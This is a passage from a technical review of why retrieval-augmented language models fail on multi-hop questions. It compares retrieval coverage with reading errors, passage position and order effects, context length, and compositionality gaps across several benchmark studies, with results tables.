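| Text supplied | Questions with every gold fact (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 passages | 14 | 58 | 42 | 38 |
| 10 passages | 28 | 60 | 48 | 44 |
| 25 passages | 44 | 64 | 62 | 46 |
| 50 passages | 58 | 72 | 70 | 64 |
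| 100 passages | 64 | 76 | 68 | 62 |
| 200 passages | 90 | 76 | 74 | 66 |
| All gold articles and 20 others | 100 | 86 | 82 | 78 |

The models scored 26 to 34 points lower with ten passages than with the gold articles. Each question is worth two points, and a rough 95% margin of error for these differences is 17 to 18 points, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain. Supplying the gold articles removed 61% to 65% of the errors the models made with ten passages.

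The retriever's top ten passages included at least one gold fact for 82% of the 2,255 answerable questions, but every gold fact for only 19%. They included every gold fact for 8% of inference questions, which require the model to identify something from several reports. The retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so it may miss a passage that is needed for a later hop but shares few words with the question. The passage on Eldon, for example, shares few words with a question about Dane.

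The team treats the share of questions for which the retriever found every gold fact as an upper limit on fully supported answers, but the share of correct answers can exceed it. With ten passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of the pilot questions correctly, although the retriever had found every gold fact for only 28%. At least 16 of its 30 correct answers therefore came without the full evidence. The model may have known the missing facts, or some questions may not have needed them all. It may also have guessed correctly on comparison questions, which may have only two plausible answers. The MultiHop-RAG comparison has no condition without passages, so it can't separate these explanations.

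Another of the team's experiments isolates the retriever better because it changes nothing else. Its questions are about scientific papers and identify each paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. The original index stored each paragraph without its paper's title, so the retriever often could not match the clue. When the team added the title to every paragraph in the index, the share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. On answerable questions, the scores of four of the five readers rose by 0.10 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open model with 30 billion parameters, rose by 0.03. Most of these readers were therefore losing a substantial number of answers because of an avoidable fault in the index. However, each question concerns a single paper, so the experiment provides little evidence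 about chains of facts across documents.

### Two facts in a long context

The same paper tests reading without any retriever. The team wrote ten pairs of facts and hid one pair at a time among unrelated sentences. One pair states that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable named FitBand and that the company is based in Mumbai. The question asks which smart wearable came from a company based in Mumbai, so the model has to use both facts.

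| Length of the context | Result on the synthetic two-hop questions |
|---|---|
| 10,000 characters | All three models gave the right answer and citations at least 98% of the time |
| Up to 700,000 characters | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly; Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93% to 100% |
| 1,000,000 characters | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered at least 98%; the text was too long for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

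These models can join two plainly stated facts, even in a text as long as several novels. But the test is easy because the surrounding sentences have little in common with the two facts, whereas the distractors in MuSiQue and the passages that a retriever ranks highly often look relevant. The test also reuses the same ten pairs of facts in different surroundings, so the results cover few ways of combining facts.

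In a harder test by the same team, the model reads a long stretch of book text with a hidden sentence saying that a character is vegan, then answers who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with salt cod. The model has to remember that brandade contains fish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 14 of 16 such questions correctly at 10,000 characters and 6 of 16 at 500,000. GPT-5 answered all 16 at 10,000 characters and 15 at 1,000,000. With so few questions, small differences mean little, but the drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is large. Near-perfect scores on synthetic tests therefore don't show that a model reads reliably whenever the evidence is present.

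Requiring citations barely changed accuracy on the synthetic questions. On MultiHop-RAG with the gold articles, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 68% to 82% and GPT-5's from 82% to 86%, but Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 80% to 78%. This sample had 50 questions, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5's score changed by more than two questions. In a larger sample of 200 questions, the open model GLM-5.2 stayed at about 88%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% to 54% and Nemotron from 75.5% to 48.2%. Citing evidence may help a strong model organise its search, but it evidently gives weaker models an extra task that interferes with answering.

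The models also often answered correctly without citing all of the evidence. With the gold articles, GPT-5 answered 86% of the pilot questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited every gold line for only 28%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 82% and 8%. A missing citation doesn't prove that the model reasoned badly. In a version of the vegan test with an added sentence about the dish's ingredients, GPT-4o cited the sentence about the character 71% of the time and the sentence about the dish 21% of the time. A model that has already learned what brandade contains doesn't need the sentence about the dish to answer.

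### Why the two conclusions differ

The definition of coverage alone can determine whether reading failures make up most of the errors. With ten passages, Gemini 3 Flash got 28 of the 50 pilot questions wrong. The retriever had found every gold fact for 14 questions, so if coverage requires every fact, at most 14 of the errors (50%) can be reading failures. If one gold fact is enough, about 41 questions were covered, assuming the full set's 82% rate applies to the pilot. The retriever can then account for at most nine errors, and at least 19 (68%) count as reading failures. The answer-string test that Zarrinkia and colleagues use is a similarly loose definition of coverage.

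The amount of text matters nearly as much. Ten passages contain at most 2,560 tokens, about a quarter of what KET-RAG supplies. Fifty passages contain up to 12,800 tokens, which makes the comparison fairer. With fifty passages, the models in the pilot scored only 12 to 14 points lower than with the gold articles, and supplying those articles removed 39% to 50% of their errors. So even in the study that attributes the errors to retrieval, about half or more of the errors made with a retrieval budget similar to KET-RAG's remained after the models received the gold articles.

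The effect of reader strength is harder to isolate because no reader appears in both studies. GPT-5 answered 86% of questions with the gold articles among 58,000 tokens of text, whereas Llama 3.1 8B answered 27.5% of the covered MuSiQue questions. MuSiQue is a harder benchmark with looser coverage, so the readers don't account for the whole difference. The sample of 200 questions allows a better comparison because all its readers received the same text. Without citations, Nemotron scored 75.5% with the gold articles and 51.0% with 200 passages, a drop of 24.5 points. If the retriever found every gold fact for 90% of these questions, as it did in the pilot, missing evidence could explain at most ten points of that drop. At least 14.5 points must then come from the form or content of the retrieved text, such as fragments without their surrounding text or passages that look relevant but aren't.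 GPT-OSS-120B lost only 7.5 points between the same two conditions.

Refusals to answer affect both studies. In the experiments on scientific papers, five proprietary models refused 24% to 40% of the answerable questions when given a plain list of three retrieved paragraphs, and 13% to 18% when given the full papers. Refusing is sensible when the right paragraph is missing. The benchmark also gives full marks for refusing unanswerable questions, which made retrieval look about as good as full papers in the overall scores. If a study reports refusals separately for complete and incomplete evidence, researchers can distinguish a cautious reader from one that failed to combine the facts.

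Neither study gave the same reader only the gold passages for its multi-hop questions, which would be the most direct test. Zarrinkia and colleagues used retrieved text in all their configurations, and the other study added 20 distractors to the gold articles. Both sets of results show how errors divide between the retriever and the reader in particular systems, but not how well the readers could do with ideal evidence.

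### Passages that the search never asked for

Some systems let a language model decide what to search for, so a passage can be missing because the model never sent a query that would find it, rather than because the retriever failed. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this search drift. In one of its examples, the question is who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but the model fixed on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and used its remaining searches on Nell's marriage.

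To measure the effect, the researchers took an existing search agent called A-RAG and added a list of the sub-questions it still had to answer. The agent runs one search and uses the results to write the list. It then searches for one unanswered sub-question at a time, records the passages that support each answer, and gives its final answer when every sub-question is answered or its search budget runs out. The retriever, the collection and the model (GPT-4o-mini) stay the same, so if the new version finds a passage that A-RAG missed, the retriever was already able to reach it. If the new version also misses the passage, a query that neither version tried might still have found it.

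On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the number of wrong answers with missing evidence fell from 382 to 234. (The match with the 382 errors in the KET-RAG study is a coincidence.)

| Label for the wrong answer | A-RAG | A-RAG with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| Abstention | 36 | 70 |
| Answer contains the key but the judge rejected it | 81 | 91 |
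| Total | 551 | 533 |

A-RAG's errors split the opposite way from those Zarrinkia and colleagues found on the same benchmark, with 69% due to missing evidence and 9% to reasoning. The two studies use different systems and readers, and they also define missing evidence differently. Wei and colleagues count evidence as missing unless every gold passage is retrieved. They could match only 87.9% of the gold passages to text in the collection. If they counted the unmatched passages as never retrieved, the figures for missing evidence are too high in both versions.

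The fall of 148 in missing-evidence errors probably overstates how much more evidence the agent found with the list. Each error gets only one label, and the labelling rules differ between the two versions. If the new agent prematurely marks a sub-question as answered, the researchers record a reasoning error even if a gold passage is missing. A-RAG has no list, so they record the same mistake as missing evidence. Abstentions are also labelled as abstentions even when evidence is missing, and there were 34 more of them with the list. Some of the 148 cases may therefore have changed label even though the agent found the same evidence. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may undercount A-RAG's premature answers. Counting the gold passages each version found would avoid this problem.

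Gains in accuracy give some independent support for the list. The share of MuSiQue answers that contained the reference answer rose from 42.0% to 49.1%, and the share that a model judge accepted rose from 44.9% to 50.2%. (The judged accuracy implies 498 errors, but the failure analysis counts 533, and the paper acknowledges a discrepancy.) With a different retriever, however, errors with missing evidence fell from 383 to 274 while judged accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 42.8%. Either the recovered passages seldom led to correct answers or much of the fall came from errors being relabelled. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the agent read about the same amount of text with and without the list, judged accuracy rose by 14.5 points with the original retriever and 13.1 with the other. This is the strongest evidence that better-directed searches can find useful passages without a better retriever.

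### Measuring how much of the evidence's benefit survives

Sorting errors by coverage ignores what a model could have answered without any passages. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* proposes a ratio that takes this into account. Each model answers the same questions in all four test conditions. The ratio, called ONCU (oracle-reference normalized context utilization), is

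ONCU(*c*) = (*S*<sub>c</sub> − *S*<sub>none</sub>) / (*S*<sub>gold</sub> − *S*<sub>none</sub>),

where *S*<sub>c</sub> is the score in the condition under study, *S*<sub>none</sub> is the score with no evidence and *S*<sub>gold</sub> is the score with gold evidence. A value of 1 means that the model gained as much as it did from gold evidence, and 0 means that the text didn't help at all.

On HotpotQA questions for which the ratio is defined, Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 of 0.212 with no evidence, 0.793 with gold evidence, 0.763 with the full context and 0.593 with three retrieved passages. The ratio is 0.551/0.581, or 0.95, for the full context and 0.381/0.581, or 0.66, for retrieval. The model therefore kept nearly all the benefit of the evidence among distractors but lost about a third of it with this retriever. (The paper's headline values, 0.91 and 0.64, are slightly lower because it computes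 a ratio for each group of similar questions, limits it to the range from 0 to 1, and then averages the groups.)

ONCU is undefined when gold evidence doesn't raise the score (*S*<sub>gold</sub> ≤ *S*<sub>none</sub>), because the denominator is then zero or negative and there is no benefit for another condition to recover. The study excluded 9 or 10 of its 38 HotpotQA groups for this reason, depending on the model. All of them contained comparison questions, on which the models already had an F1 of 0.70 to 0.78 with no passages. The average over the remaining groups therefore describes only questions that the evidence helps to answer, so the study also reports ordinary scores for all questions.

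A model with a high ratio can still make many mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B's ratio of 0.95 is relative to a gold score of 0.793, so it leaves out the errors that remain with gold evidence. A low ratio for retrieved text could mean that passages were missing or that the model misread them. The full-context condition is easier to interpret because the evidence is always present. In the study's synthetic tests, Qwen2.5-14B failed to use facts in a long text that it could use in a few retrieved passages. Its full-context ratio fell from 0.999 with 4,000 tokens to 0.163 with 32,000, while its ratio with retrieved passages stayed at 1.000.

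The ratio can also exceed 1, before the study limits it, when a model can do better than it does in the gold condition. For GPT-4o in the chemistry tests, iterative retrieval would have a ratio of 2.07 against the ordinary gold score and 1.09 against the chain-of-thought gold score.

### When retrieval is complete

Missing evidence cannot explain a difference in accuracy between the retrieved and gold conditions if the comparison includes only questions for which the retriever found everything. *VELD-QA* makes this comparison on long visual documents, but most of its questions are not multi-hop. Its chart questions come from single-page documents, and 85% of its table and layout questions need evidence from only one page. The results therefore mainly measure how well models read a page when other pages are present.

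| Model | Gold pages (%) | Three retrieved pages (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 72.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 59.4 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 51.7 | 18.7 |

These losses cover all questions, whether or not the retriever found every gold page. For GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models, the loss was small when the retriever found them all and much larger when it did not, so better retrieval would recover most of what they lost. The two Gemini models lost a lot even with every gold page present, and they often cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Their retriever was also better, finding 88% of the gold pages on non-chart questions, compared with 83% for the other models' retriever. The main problem on the same benchmark can therefore be retrieval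 for one model and reading for another.

Even with the gold pages, the best model missed about 18% of questions, and many of these errors came from reading tables rather than combining facts. When GPT-5.4 received a typed copy of the relevant tables along with the gold pages, its accuracy on table questions rose by 13.2 points. On tables from financial reports, it rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. The page images already contained the same table data, so this model read the evidence much less accurately from images than from text.

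## Overlooking evidence among other passages

A language model can fail to use a passage that is already in its prompt. For the question about Lloyd Dane, it might overlook the passage on Eldon because 18 distractors surround the two gold passages. Zhang and colleagues call this a recognition failure, as distinct from a synthesis failure, in which the model finds both passages but doesn't combine them. To tell the two apart, they moved the gold passages around the prompt and, in some runs, told the model where to find them.

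### Moving the gold passages

The experiment used 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about invented news events, which no model can know from training. Every prompt contained 18 numbered passages, two gold and 16 distractors, which the researchers treated as three blocks of six. In one test, both gold passages were in the same block, with one in the first position and the other between one and five places later, and in a second test they were in different blocks. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions. One of them, Qwen3-8B, answered them both with and without its thinking mode.

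On MuSiQue, moving both gold passages to another block changed accuracy by 8.3 points on average, while changing the distance between them within a block changed it by only 1.9. Ministral-8B, which varied most, matched the answer key on 29.7% of questions when the gold passages were in the first block, 18.7% in the middle block and 15.0% in the last.

When the gold passages were in different blocks, accuracy stayed below the average of the two single-block scores. Ministral-8B scored 21.5% with one passage in the first block and one in the middle. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect, because the worst-placed passage limits accuracy. But some of the shortfall is expected if a model has an independent chance of spotting each passage. Those chances multiply, so the score for a split pair should be the geometric mean of the two single-block scores. Here that is 23.6%, only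 two points above the observed score.

Three-hop questions give better support. The table shows exact match on 757 of them, with an added column for the score expected when one passage moves from the first block to the last, if the chances of overlooking each passage are independent. The expected score is *B*<sup>2/3</sup>*T*<sup>1/3</sup>, where *B* is the score with all three passages in the first block and *T* is the score with all three in the last.

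| Model | All in first block (%) | Two in first, one in last (%) | Predicted for that split (%) | All in last block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 19.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 20.9 | 9.6 | 16.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.1 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.4 | 23.5 | 28.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.9 | 21.7 | 26.3 | 20.3 |

Every model did worse than predicted, and for most of them moving one passage hurt performance about as much as moving all three. But the researchers always moved the third gold passage, so the table overstates the effect if that passage is harder to spot than the other two.

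### Telling the model where to look

To find out whether the models were overlooking the passages, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction that began "The answer is in Document X and Document Y". When the instruction gave the correct document numbers, it raised MuSiQue accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points if the gold passages were in the last block, and by up to 12.2 points if they were in different blocks. Accuracy also varied less between blocks. Across both benchmarks, 62 of 72 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level. NeoQA scores depended less on position to begin with and gained less.

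In a supplementary test on 600 MuSiQue questions, an instruction with wrong numbers cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 38.2% to 19.0% when the gold passages were in the first block. When the gold passages were split between the first and middle blocks, an instruction with one right number and one wrong one still raised the model's accuracy, from 30.5% with no instruction to 35.8%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models can combine the facts but are limited by recognition. However, besides drawing attention to a passage, the instruction reduces the candidates from 18 to two, which may also make the reasoning easier. The researchers therefore treat the gain as an upper estimate of the effect of overlooking evidence.

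The instruction also implies that an answer exists. The MuSiQue prompt allowed a model to declare a question unanswerable, so some of the gain may come from the model abstaining less often. Qwen2.5-7B's scores suggest that something like this happened. On four-hop questions, it scored up to 23.0% when given the correct passage numbers among 18 passages, but only 17.8% when given the gold passages alone. Making the evidence easier to find cannot explain that difference, because the gold-only prompt contained no other passages.

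The researchers also measured attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes as the model computes the next one. With correct numbers, Qwen2.5-7B gave more weight to the gold passages. But the researchers chose 100 NeoQA questions that the model answered correctly with the instruction, favouring those it had answered wrongly without the instruction. The measurement therefore doesn't show how often low attention causes errors in general.

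### Errors that remain without distractors

The gold-only scores are a better test of the claim about the bottleneck. Llama 3.1 8B matched the answer key on 40.5% of two-hop MuSiQue questions with the gold passages alone and on an average of 23.3% with distractors, so its error rate rose from 59.5% to 76.7%. If it missed all the same questions again with distractors, about 78% of its errors with distractors also occurred without them. Under the same assumption, the share is 81% for Qwen2.5-14B with the gold passages in its worst block.

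Recognition failures can explain why accuracy depends on position, but they are not the main source of these models' errors. Strict scoring inflates the number of remaining errors. But even if more lenient scoring added 15 points, the researchers' highest estimate, Llama would still miss about 45% of the questions when given only the gold passages.

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that thinking models score as well with distractors as with only the gold passages. They tested one such model, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, and their appendix states that distractors still lowered its accuracy on MuSiQue, so the finding seems to hold only for NeoQA. Giving the model the correct passage numbers raised its MuSiQue accuracy by 4.2 to 5.4 points when the gold passages were in different blocks, compared with 6.9 to 8.1 points without thinking. By that measure, thinking reduced the accuracy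 lost to overlooking evidence by about a third. On NeoQA, where the researchers counted tokens, the model wrote about six times as much text when thinking.

Thinking barely changed Qwen3-8B's gold-only score on MuSiQue, which was 42.5% without it and 44.7% with it, but a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's gold-only score in the chemistry tests by 22 points. Perhaps many of Qwen3-8B's remaining misses are abstentions or correct answers marked wrong for their wording, which longer reasoning wouldn't fix.

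### Distance between the passages

Earlier work had found that the distance between gold passages matters. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and two open models 20 passages per question, with the gold passages either next to each other or separated by distractors. GPT-3.5 and one of the open models, MPT-7B, were generally more accurate when the gold passages were adjacent. Chain-of-thought prompting raised both models' scores but didn't remove their dependence on position.

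Moving two passages apart also changes the position of at least one of them in the prompt, and models often use the middle of a prompt less well than its ends, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Some of the loss that Baker and colleagues attribute to distance may therefore be due to position. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025, *Masking in Multi-hop QA*) had the same problem in a later experiment. They kept the last gold passage at the end of the prompt and put up to five distractors between each gold passage and the next. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B without extra training generally fell as the number of distractors rose, but each added distractor also pushed the earlier gold passages towards the middle.

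The block design avoids much of this confusion. Qwen2.5-14B scored 29.1% on MuSiQue when the gold passages were in the first and last blocks, 12 places apart, and 27.7% when they were in the middle and last blocks, only six places apart. The model did slightly worse when the passages were closer together, so distance can't be the main influence there.

That result doesn't hold for every kind of question. Zhang and colleagues also tested the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that depend on a logical rule. With both gold passages in the first block, Qwen2.5-14B scored 36.6% when the passages were adjacent and 25.0% when they were five places apart. Ministral-8B's score fell from 31.7% to 20.7%.

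Another result from the same benchmark suggests that the blocks are too coarse. On questions that follow a simple chain of two facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.7% with the gold passages in positions 1 and 7, and 24.6% with them in positions 6 and 12. Both pairs have one passage in the first block and one in the middle block, the same distance apart. The first score is almost as high as the 34.6% with both passages in the first block, so much of that block's advantage may come from the very first position. The single-block test couldn't reveal this because it always put a gold passage in the opening position. On MuSiQue, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the passages moved within their blocks, so the effect of position within a block evidently depends on the benchmark.

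### Why the order of passages can matter

Most current language models use causal attention, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Suppose the passage on Eldon comes before the passage on Lloyd Dane. When the model processes the Eldon passage, it doesn't yet have the information that Dane comes from there, so its internal representation of that passage can't reflect the connection. The model can still make the link later, when it processes the Dane passage or writes its answer, but it has fewer steps left to do so. If the Dane passage comes first, the model already has the bridge entity when it reaches the Eldon passage.

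In *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how much the order of passages can affect answers when a prompt contains no distractors. They gave four small models the gold passages for 200 MuSiQue questions at each number of hops, in every possible order (two for a two-hop question, 24 for a four-hop question). For each question, they compared the orders in which the model assigned the correct answer its highest and lowest probability. F1 scores differed by 10 to 26 points between the two, with larger gaps for questions with more hops.

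These gaps are larger than anyone could gain by sorting the passages, because picking the best order for each question requires knowing the correct answer. Selecting the best and worst orders also creates a gap even when no order is better in general. If a model had an independent 50% chance of success with each order, the better of two orders would succeed 75% of the time and the worse 25%. With 24 orders, the gap would be nearly 100 points. Yu and colleagues selected orders by probability rather than by whether the answer was right, which makes the distortion smaller, but selection may still explain part of the gap's growth from two hops to four. The experiment does show that a model can fail on a question with the passages in one order and succeed with the same passages in another.

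Ordering the passages by a fixed rule has a much smaller effect. Huang and colleagues arranged the gold passages of all 2,417 MuSiQue development questions either in the order of the reasoning chain or in reverse, with the distractors still present. For eight Qwen and Llama models without extra training, neither arrangement changed accuracy by more than about two points compared with the original order, and accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

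They also tried to choose an order without knowing the answer. They shuffled the passages 20 times for each question and kept the answer from the shuffle in which Qwen2.5-7B concentrated the most attention on a single passage. This raised the model's accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%, a much smaller gain than the gaps Yu and colleagues found. The selected shuffles usually had the passage for the final hop near the end of the prompt, so position probably contributed as well as order.

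### Letting passages see each other

If causal attention is responsible for order effects, removing it should reduce them. Huang and colleagues tested this by changing the attention mask, which determines which tokens can attend to which. Under the ordinary mask, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Their two-way mask also lets tokens in the supplied context attend to later tokens in that context, so a passage can draw on passages that come after it. They trained each of the eight models on MuSiQue twice, once with each mask.

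The two-way mask raised every model's accuracy, by 0.5 to 7.8 points. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 58.0% to 63.0%. The mask also made the order of the passages less important. With the ordinary mask, the trained models scored 4.3 points higher on average when the passages followed the reasoning chain than when they were reversed. The two-way mask reduced this difference to 1.6 points.

How a model responds to passage order depends on its training as well as on causal attention. Flan-T5, an older family of models, was designed to read its input with two-way attention, yet four of its five sizes still scored 3.6 to 4.6 points higher with the passages in reasoning order. Huang and colleagues suggest that this preference comes from Flan-T5's training data. The Qwen and Llama models consistently did better with reasoning order only after training on MuSiQue, even though the training passages were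 in no particular order.

### Repeating the context

Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require changing the model. They repeat the whole set of passages in the prompt. If the prompt contains the Eldon passage, the Dane passage and then both again, the model can use the first Dane passage followed by the second Eldon passage. In general, *k* copies of a context contain every possible order of *k* gold passages, because the model can take the first passage it needs from the first copy, the second from the second copy, and so on. Since users rarely know how many passages a question needs, the researchers used two or three copies.

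| F1 on MuSiQue, distractors included | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2 hops | 32.1 | 39.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 hops | 26.2 | 38.2 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4 hops | 27.1 | 34.1 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 2 hops | 45.3 | 52.5 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 3 hops | 42.0 | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 4 hops | 40.0 | 42.5 | 42.9 |

The gains are substantial given that repetition adds no information, and some evidence ties them to the order of the passages. Repetition helped Llama most when the passages started in their worst order. With three copies, GPT-4o-mini gained 5.4 points on HotpotQA's bridge questions but nothing on its comparison questions, which a reader can answer by looking up the two facts in either order.

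Better order is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Repetition also raised GPT-4o-mini's score by about three points on the comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA. In a separate test, the researchers moved the gold passages through the prompt as a group, and repetition helped most when the passages were in the middle, where models are most likely to overlook them. A second copy gives the model another chance to notice a passage, whatever the order. However, repetition makes the prompt two or three times as long and repeats irrelevant text too. In a synthetic task, Qwen2.5-7B improved with the first few repetitions and then got worse, but it did not decline when the context contained no irrelevant facts.

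### Longer prompts and more documents

Distractors also make a prompt longer, and length can lower accuracy even if the extra text is blank. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming and put filler between the information and the question. They tested retrieval, meaning the model's ability to find text in its own prompt, by asking it to copy the problem word for word. When essays were used as filler to bring the prompt to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, as many as in the short version, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

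The researchers then made the filler progressively less distracting. Accuracy still dropped when they replaced the essays with spaces, and when they put the spaces before the problem so that the evidence stayed next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, and only the number of positions between the two changed. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%, and accuracy fell by at least 7.9 points on all the other tasks they gave to Llama and Mistral-7B. Du and colleagues link this to training, which may give models too little practice with text that far apart.

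None of these main tasks is multi-hop, and the prompts are much longer than those in the position experiment. MuSiQue passages average 85 words, so 18 of them total only about 1,500 words. With the shortest masked filler, 3,750 tokens, Llama's scores fell by 1.7 to 11.3 points, depending on the task. Length may therefore explain some of the difference between gold-only scores and scores among distractors, but it can't explain why accuracy changes when the gold passages move within a prompt of fixed length.

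As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant text and then answer from that copy in a new, short prompt. Mistral-7B's accuracy on arithmetic problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained much less on a question-answering task that can require several documents. Copying raised its score from 71.2% to 73.2% with 4,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% with 128,000. It barely reduced the loss of about eight points between the two lengths, probably because the model still had to find the right passages in the long text first.

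Language models can find multi-hop questions harder when the same amount of text comes from more documents. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) found this in the models they tested for *More Documents, Same Length*, which varied the number of documents in a multi-hop task while keeping the total length and the position of the relevant information constant. They conclude that handling many documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long context. A retriever that returns many short passages may therefore make the task harder than one that returns a few long ones, even if both supply the same evidence.

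### How far newer models share these problems

A modest increase in model size doesn't remove the position effect. Qwen2.5-32B scored 38.2% with the gold passages in the first block and 32.0% with them in the middle, and giving the model the correct passage numbers still added 9 to 12 points. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any larger models.

Length seems to affect stronger models less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on arithmetic word problems but only 1.0 on general knowledge, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the arithmetic. (The published results for Claude have identical rows for two different tasks, which suggests a copying error.) GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash also scored nearly perfectly on long synthetic texts, although that test was easy.

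None of these studies ran a comparable position experiment on the current frontier models. The nearest evidence comes from *VELD-QA*, where GPT-6 Astra and the Claude 5.5 models showed a small loss when every gold page was present. That test used only three retrieved pages and few multi-hop questions, so it does not show whether such a model would still overlook one of four gold passages among many similar passages.

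## Failing to combine facts that are in view

A model can find every passage it needs and still answer wrongly. This is a combination failure if the model gives each needed fact correctly when asked for it alone, but wrongly answers the question that combines them. Astaraki and colleagues counted a broader category in chemistry, composition failures, which includes any wrong answer given when the expected answer appears in the retrieved text.

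### Forms of combination failure

A model may stop at the bridge entity, as when it answers "Eldon" to the question about Lloyd Dane.

A model may also swap one entity for another of the same type. In *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022) asked a model who was president in 2011 of the country where Corona beer is made. The model answered the two separate questions correctly, naming Mexico and then Felipe Calderón, but answered the combined question with Juan Manuel Santos, who was president of Colombia.

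A model can also drop one of the question's conditions. If it ignored the date in the Corona question, it might name a different Mexican president. In a second example from Jiang and colleagues, the model was asked in which years the Detroit Pistons won the basketball championship by four games to one. It could list the team's titles and pick out the two with that score, but it answered the combined question with 2002, a year when Detroit didn't win.

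A model can get a comparison or calculation wrong. One 2WikiMultiHopQA question asks whether Theodor Haecker (1879–1945) or Harry Vaughan Watkins (1875–1945) lived longer. A model could copy all four years correctly and still wrongly choose Haecker.

A model's written reasoning shows where a chain goes wrong, though not always why. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelled 1,080 answers by six reasoning models. They compared the documents each model used with those the question required, and noted wrong entities, missing steps, extra steps and misread questions. The most common fault was using more documents than necessary. On four-hop questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought in irrelevant documents before finishing the chain 45% of the time, and a small distilled version of DeepSeek R1 did so 73% of the time. These percentages match five and eight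 cases out of eleven, so the sample may have been that small. Straying from the expected path also does not always lead to a wrong answer, since the full DeepSeek R1 often did so and still answered most MuSiQue questions correctly.

### The compositionality gap and sub-question tests

In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for how often a model gets a two-hop question wrong when it answers both sub-questions correctly. The gap was about 40% for GPT-3 models. Larger models recalled more single facts, but the gap did not close. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms that newer models also have a gap.

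Press and colleagues gave their models no passages, so the models had to recall the facts from memory. To answer a multi-hop question directly from memory, a model must recall the bridge entity, which links the two facts, and use it to recall the second fact before writing the first word of the answer. When both facts are in the prompt, the model only has to find them and match the bridge entity between them. A gap measured from memory therefore doesn't show how often models fail when given the correct evidence.

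Later studies also calculate the rate of combination failures from different totals. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 multi-hop questions wrong, including 6 of the 50 for which it answers both sub-questions correctly. Those 6 combination failures are 12% of the questions with both sub-questions answered correctly, 6% of all questions and 15% of the errors.

Jiang and colleagues used the first of these measures on two small models from before the current generation. The gap was 15% for a model answering from memory and 12% for one given passages. The 12% may overstate the difficulty of combining facts, because the model had to search four passages for the joined question but only two for each sub-question. The model also had trouble understanding the wording of joined questions. It scored 34.0% on them when trained only on single-hop questions, and 53.9% when the training also included pairs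 of single-hop questions written one after the other.

In a more recent test, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) supplied only the gold documents. For *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, they removed every question that their models could answer from an incomplete set of documents, then tested Gemma 3 27B on the rest. Of the English HotpotQA questions it got wrong, it had answered both sub-questions correctly in 14% of cases. It had failed at least one sub-question in the rest, so most of its errors were not strictly combination failures. When questions and documents were in the same language, the share of errors with both sub-questions correct ranged from 3% in Russian to 18% in Chinese.

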